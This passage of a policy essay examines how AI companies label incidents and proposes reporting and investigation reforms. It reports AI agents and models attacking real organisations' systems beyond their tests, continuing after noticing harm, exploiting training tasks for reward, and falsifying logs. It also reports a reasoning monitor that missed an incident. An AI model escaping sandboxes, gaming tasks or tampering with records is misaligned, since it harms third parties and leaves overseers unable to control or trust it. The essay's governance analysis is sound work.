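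CNN reported that the company blamed a "rogue employee". That phrase does not appear in the statement as VentureBeat gives it, but it does appear in Grok's reply to a user who asked what had happened. Another Grok reply, to a journalist, described Musk as an unlikely culprit. Neither reply is evidence of who edited Grok's prompt, because a chatbot has no special access to that information.

"Unauthorized modification" is a useful label for a company in xAI's position. It attributes the incident to a person, so customers need not distrust the model, and it separates that person from the company. That separation is weaker than it looks, because if an employee can change what a chatbot tells the public in the middle of the night without anyone's approval, the company's controls have also failed. xAI admitted this by promising new controls, although Babuschkin had said in February that the system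 was "working as it should".

No outsider has confirmed or disproved either explanation. In February, users could read the instruction, so they had to trust xAI only about who had added it and why. In May, xAI named nobody and gave no technical detail. Critics suspected Musk because he had made similar claims about South Africa, which is a reason to investigate but not proof. xAI's records of changes to the prompt should show which account made the edit and whether anyone approved it.

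Repeated trouble with the same prompt makes it harder for xAI to keep labeling each episode as one person's misconduct. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI responded by removing a directive from the prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged the toxic answers.

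### Anthropic's change of label

Anthropic changed its label in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. After OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar escapes. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The Claude models were supposed to attack fictional targets and were told they had no internet access, but a test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

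Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model that lets it act.) Anthropic contrasted them with OpenAI's case, in which the models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The Claude models had used a path already open and, Anthropic said, had believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

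On September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It still said the incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the tests properly, but it now also blamed the models for misaligned behavior of two kinds, "biased reasoning" (reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and "recklessness". Anthropic had used Claude's own words to make claims about what Claude believed, and it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims".

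The change was based on new experiments. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the episode and changed what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A false belief therefore could not fully explain its actions.

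Anthropic says it got the first label wrong because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It published a week after starting its review, which supports this explanation. It then chose a label that made its product look worse, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save money.

The July report complicates this case because it already contained much of the contrary evidence. It said that one model had recognized a real company's systems and kept attacking, and that Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Anthropic interpreted these facts generously, but it also wrote that there was no "perfectly sharp distinction" between the two kinds of failure.

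The correction also fits the model, on a cynical reading. Anthropic was already discussing an outside investigation with METR in July, and by September it had signed an agreement that gave METR wide access to its records and staff. METR was therefore likely to contradict the label if it was wrong, and correcting it first would be less damaging. Anthropic also sells itself as a careful company, so candor may have hurt it less than it would hurt a rival. None of this shows that Anthropic chose the July label deliberately, and of the four cases, this one has the strongest evidence of honest error.

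The September report also points to a source of error specific to AI. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behavior, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. People can make the same mistake, so a developer that relies on a model's own account of an incident may choose a favorable label even if no employee is trying to mislead anyone.

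### Telling strategy from error

An early label can be wrong because the facts are missing, as they were when Hugging Face first blamed an unknown attacker. A sudden flood of traffic looks much the same at first whether it comes from criminals or television viewers. Some reporting rules require a view of the cause within 24 hours.

If companies mislabeled incidents only through honest errors caused by missing facts, however, they would blame themselves too harshly about as often as too gently. In all four cases, the first label suited the organization that gave it. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and these are well known partly because somebody disputed the label, while companies that blame themselves by mistake rarely make the news.

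A company can also settle on a wrong but convenient label without anyone deciding to deceive, because people tend to question unwelcome explanations and stop looking once they find a comfortable one. This may best explain the FCC case, and perhaps Anthropic's first report.

To separate the two, an investigator would need to know what the company knew when it spoke, and how it behaved afterwards.

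| Evidence | Suggests strategy | Suggests error |
|---|---|---|
| Dated logs and internal messages | Staff had found another cause before the announcement | Staff believed the label, or did not yet know |
| The company's own response | It did not treat the event as the kind of incident it announced | It followed the procedures for that kind of incident |
| Statements to different audiences | The insurer, the court and the public each heard a different cause | Everyone heard the same cause, with the same doubts |
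| New facts | The company repeated the label after learning that it was wrong | The company corrected it promptly, even at a cost |
| Access for outsiders | The company withheld the records that would settle the matter | The company let an independent investigator see them |

No single row is conclusive. The FCC's failure to follow its own procedures could mean that officials did not believe there had been an attack, or that they believed it and responded badly. A company may withhold records to protect customers' secrets. The first row is usually the most informative, but most of that evidence is inside the company, and outsiders see it only if a court, a regulator or a whistleblower makes it public.

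Outsiders can often find evidence of share dealing for themselves, and an executive who sells shares before news of a cyberattack comes out probably thinks the attack is material. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where companies had kept cyberattacks quiet. They also found that managers were less likely to trade on undisclosed attacks where state law clearly required companies to report them than where disclosure was left to the managers' discretion.

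## Rules that make the label matter less

A company can gain from a wrong label when a duty or payment depends on the label and nobody outside the company can check it. Some proposed reforms would require companies to report incidents whatever the cause. Others would give outsiders the evidence or legal power to work out the cause.

### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Arnold and Llerena object that the state AI laws require a developer to know too much before it has to report. A developer often can't tell whether its model deceived it, or whether an attack shows increased catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. Reports are supposed to start the investigation, but these laws make the duty to report depend on its findings.

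These rules would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risk. Such events include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The rules would also give more attention to models that a developer uses only internally, which are often more capable than its public ones and may have fewer safeguards. If an engineer connected a hacking test to the internet by mistake, the developer would have to report the resulting break-in because the test's isolation had failed.

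However, a developer that had published a warning about some behavior could say that the behavior was not "unexpected" and did not need to be reported. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories over time, which helps, but a short list of events that always require a report would be harder to dispute. The World Health Organization has such a list. Countries must notify the organization of even a single case of smallpox or SARS, whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate.

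Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in a framework for deciding which incidents need an international response. Under the framework, responders escalate an incident at once if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, its weights have leaked, or its developer has lost control of it. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and rejected the intent behind the incident, because responders can rarely determine intent early and don't need to know it to decide whether to escalate. They also rejected the system's level of autonomy as a separate criterion.

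The researchers tried the framework on ten incidents and variations of them. Using it, they escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One of the two alerts concerned an AI coding agent that had researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code. They could classify the incident even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. The test was modest because the researchers applied their own framework to cases they had picked and did not measure how many trivial events it would catch.

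That last gap matters because companies worry that broad triggers would flood regulators with minor reports. For frontier developers, the numbers so far look manageable. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and California's complaint against OpenAI alleges over 80 losses of control. A small office could read that many short reports, but it might not keep up if developers ran a hundred times as many agents.

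Arnold and Llerena would limit the reporting burden by keeping most reports brief and letting developers submit the less urgent ones periodically, perhaps anonymized and combined. Only the most severe incidents would need a rapid report, and a simple notice could come first. But if reports are combined, an agency that sees only a total can't tell whether ten escapes had ten causes or one. The EU's rules for financial firms handle this better. Gomez and colleagues explain that those firms must group incidents that share a root cause and assess them together, so several small failures can add up to a reportable one.

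### Reports with several causes

A report can also do less damage if it doesn't force the company to choose one cause. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can share these criteria and still keep their own laws on what happens next. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a more specialized form for attacks on AI systems, based on interviews with 12 industry experts. The form has separate entries for the root cause, the attacker's intent, the type of attack, who had access to what, and which security measures were in place.

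If a stranger's hidden instructions lead the retailer's AI agent to delete half the customer records, the retailer would record those instructions on this form as the type of attack, and the agent's permission to delete live records under access. It would not have to decide whether the stranger or the engineer was the cause.

The form has more than 25 questions, and its designers expect complaints about bureaucracy. They answer that companies could copy many of the details from documents they already keep about their models, and that regulators could adopt a shorter version. More seriously, the form does not cover AI systems used to attack others, and does not yet handle AI agents or groups of them. It would therefore need substantial changes to cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

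First reports also need room for correction, because the first explanation of an incident can prove too alarming or too innocent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, and says that researchers who looked closely at alarming behavior have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's investigation instead moved from an innocent explanation to a worse one.

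Gomez and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by attaching a confidence level to the finding that AI caused an incident. Companies could do the same for every cause they report. On July 16, Hugging Face could have reported high confidence that AI agents had carried out the intrusion and low confidence that a criminal had sent them. Changing the second claim five days later would have looked like an update rather than a reversal.

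A company could abuse such a form by listing so many causes that none seems important. Regulators could make that harder by asking, for each cause, whether the incident would still have happened without it. In the retailer's case, the answer is probably no for both the hidden instructions and the permission, and readers would learn more from those answers than from a list.

### An investigator who did not choose the label

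Even a good form depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the public knows about the hacking incidents at AI companies only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have discovered or confirmed them.

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a body to investigate AI incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The NTSB investigates air accidents and can demand documents and testimony, and airlines must preserve the wreckage and records. An AI equivalent could examine the systems involved and hire outside experts.

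The NTSB separates finding a cause from deciding who pays. It names a probable cause and any contributing factors, but federal law bars the use of its final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines can help with the technical work, but they can't send anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. Similar rules for investigating AI incidents would give companies less reason to fight over the label during the investigation, though they could still fight over it in court.

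Arnold and Llerena would protect confidential information by law, open investigations only when clear triggers are met, limit each one to the incident, and give one agency priority. These rules answer most of the objection developers would raise, that investigators might expose trade secrets or duplicate one another's work. But a narrow definition of "the incident" could exclude earlier warnings that explain it.

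The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts set up in 2022, shows what such a body can do and how easily the government can stop it. Although the board couldn't compel evidence, its 2024 report found that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable and criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the root cause on its website. Microsoft had admitted the inaccuracy to the board in November 2023 but corrected the page only in March 2024, after the board's repeated questions. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining intrusions into US phone companies. The board existed under an executive order, which made it much easier to stop than the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which exists under an act of Congress.

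For now, AI developers choose their own outside reviewers. METR's work on the Hugging Face intrusion is the best example so far, but METR had much less access than it had recommended in July for a thorough investigation.

| What METR recommended | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the unreleased model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
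| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with staff |
| Searches of training data for similar behavior | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| An assessment of whether the planned fixes would work | Planned fixes were out of scope |

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. The main limit on its independence is that a developer that dislikes a review can choose not to invite the reviewer back. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal accused the company of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted the reviewers' access to information (Blumenthal, 2026).

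OpenAI can point out that it let the reviewers return twice after their first visit. It also let employees of METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks trying to defeat its internal monitoring, and METR's *Updates* reports that they found several new weaknesses. Reviewers who need a company's permission can evidently still publish unwelcome findings, but they can't insist on studying something the company doesn't want examined.

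The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, offers a partial alternative. It would require incident reporting and independent audits, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported the day it was introduced on a House bill under which the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Auditors could find an unused monitoring system before an incident, but they might not have the time or powers to reconstruct the incident afterward.

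### Logs and confidential early reports

Investigators cannot establish a cause if the evidence is gone. At a NIST workshop, James Perry of CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as short-lived and "often unlogged". Another speaker, Kyriakos Lambros, warned that investigations of AI agents fail unless the company has recorded, before the incident, what it needs to reproduce the agent's behavior. An agent may act differently each time it runs, so investigators need the exact model version, instructions, permissions and sequence of actions.

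Evidence about an incident can be lost before anyone acts to preserve it. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. AI logs can be lost the same way. In the United States, a company generally has to start preserving evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which is too late if a weekly deletion schedule has already erased the logs. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but not before December 2027.

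A broader duty would raise privacy problems, since an agent's logs may contain customers' messages and medical or financial details. Lawmakers could reduce the privacy risk by setting a short normal retention period and requiring companies to preserve the relevant logs as soon as they suspect an incident. They would also have to deal with agents that falsify records, as OpenAI's did. METR argues that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, this means an agent should not be able to edit the only copy of its log.

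Forlini also points out that OpenAI's technical report left out the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. A log of the agents' actions without their instructions would only partly show whether human error was involved.

Companies will say more in an early report if it can't be used against them in court. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University recommended at the NIST workshop that the United States combine a federal database and mandatory disclosure with a confidential way to submit reports. CIRCIA, the federal reporting law for critical infrastructure, contains a useful compromise in which litigants can't use a company's report as evidence but can still obtain the ordinary logs and emails behind it.

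*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers near misses and voluntary reporting alongside mandatory thresholds. Pilots can voluntarily report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI might persuade an engineer who gave an agent too much access to report the mistake before the agent deletes anything.

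Confidentiality could let a company tell the regulator about a human error while telling the public that it was attacked. Confidentiality should therefore cover only the early report, and the regulator should be free to publish its own findings later.

### Why the law still needs causes

A law that ignored causes altogether would make incidents harder to prevent. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the intrusion. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One agent copied the answer from the program it was supposed to recreate and got credit for completing the task.

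Fixing the software flaw that let the agents escape would have blocked one escape route without changing that habit. The tasks were another cause. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%, so removing impossible tasks might have prevented much of the cheating. A regulator that recorded only "break-in, five datasets copied" would not learn about these causes.

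Fair liability also depends on what caused the incident. A company that must pay for every accident has a reason to prevent them, so courts can sometimes hold a single developer liable without proof that it was careless. But when a developer, a deployer and a hacker have all contributed, a court has to know what each one did to divide the damages fairly. If it always made the deployer pay, the developer would have less reason to fix a dangerous model. Criminal courts also need to know whether the harm was deliberate, because an accident and an attack can cause identical damage.

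It is better to ask about the cause later. Gomez and colleagues partly do this. In their framework, intent does not affect whether an incident is escalated, but root causes are used to connect it with earlier incidents. They still have to ask at the outset whether AI was involved.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under these rules

If all of these reforms had been in force in 2026, OpenAI would have owed the government a short notice when one of its teams saw the first warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The notice would have put the warning on record outside the company, but it might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff let the tests continue after the June alert, and an official reading the notice might have been no more alarmed than they were.

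Under such rules, Hugging Face could have reported an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin in July, and OpenAI could have added its own role once it learned of it. Neither would have had to decide first whether the event was an attack or a deception. A federal investigator could have ordered OpenAI to keep the unreleased model in working order and examined the training, safeguards and warnings as well as one week of the agents' behavior.

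Companies would still have reasons to prefer one label over another. Insurance policies are private contracts, so a company whose policy pays more for an attack than for a malfunction would still prefer to report an attack. Insurers could sell cover with one limit for every kind of outage, but they would probably charge more for it. In a negligence suit, OpenAI would still rather talk about the unknown flaw in another company's software than about its own unused monitoring. Companies would also continue to choose the words in the first day's headlines. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and many customers will have made up their minds by then.

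The reforms could even give developers a new incentive to monitor less, because they would have to report whatever their monitoring detects. Arnold and Llerena recognize a similar problem with risk assessments and would set minimum requirements for them. Monitoring needs minimum requirements too, because a duty to report only what it noticed would not have given OpenAI a reason to use its monitoring software on the tests.
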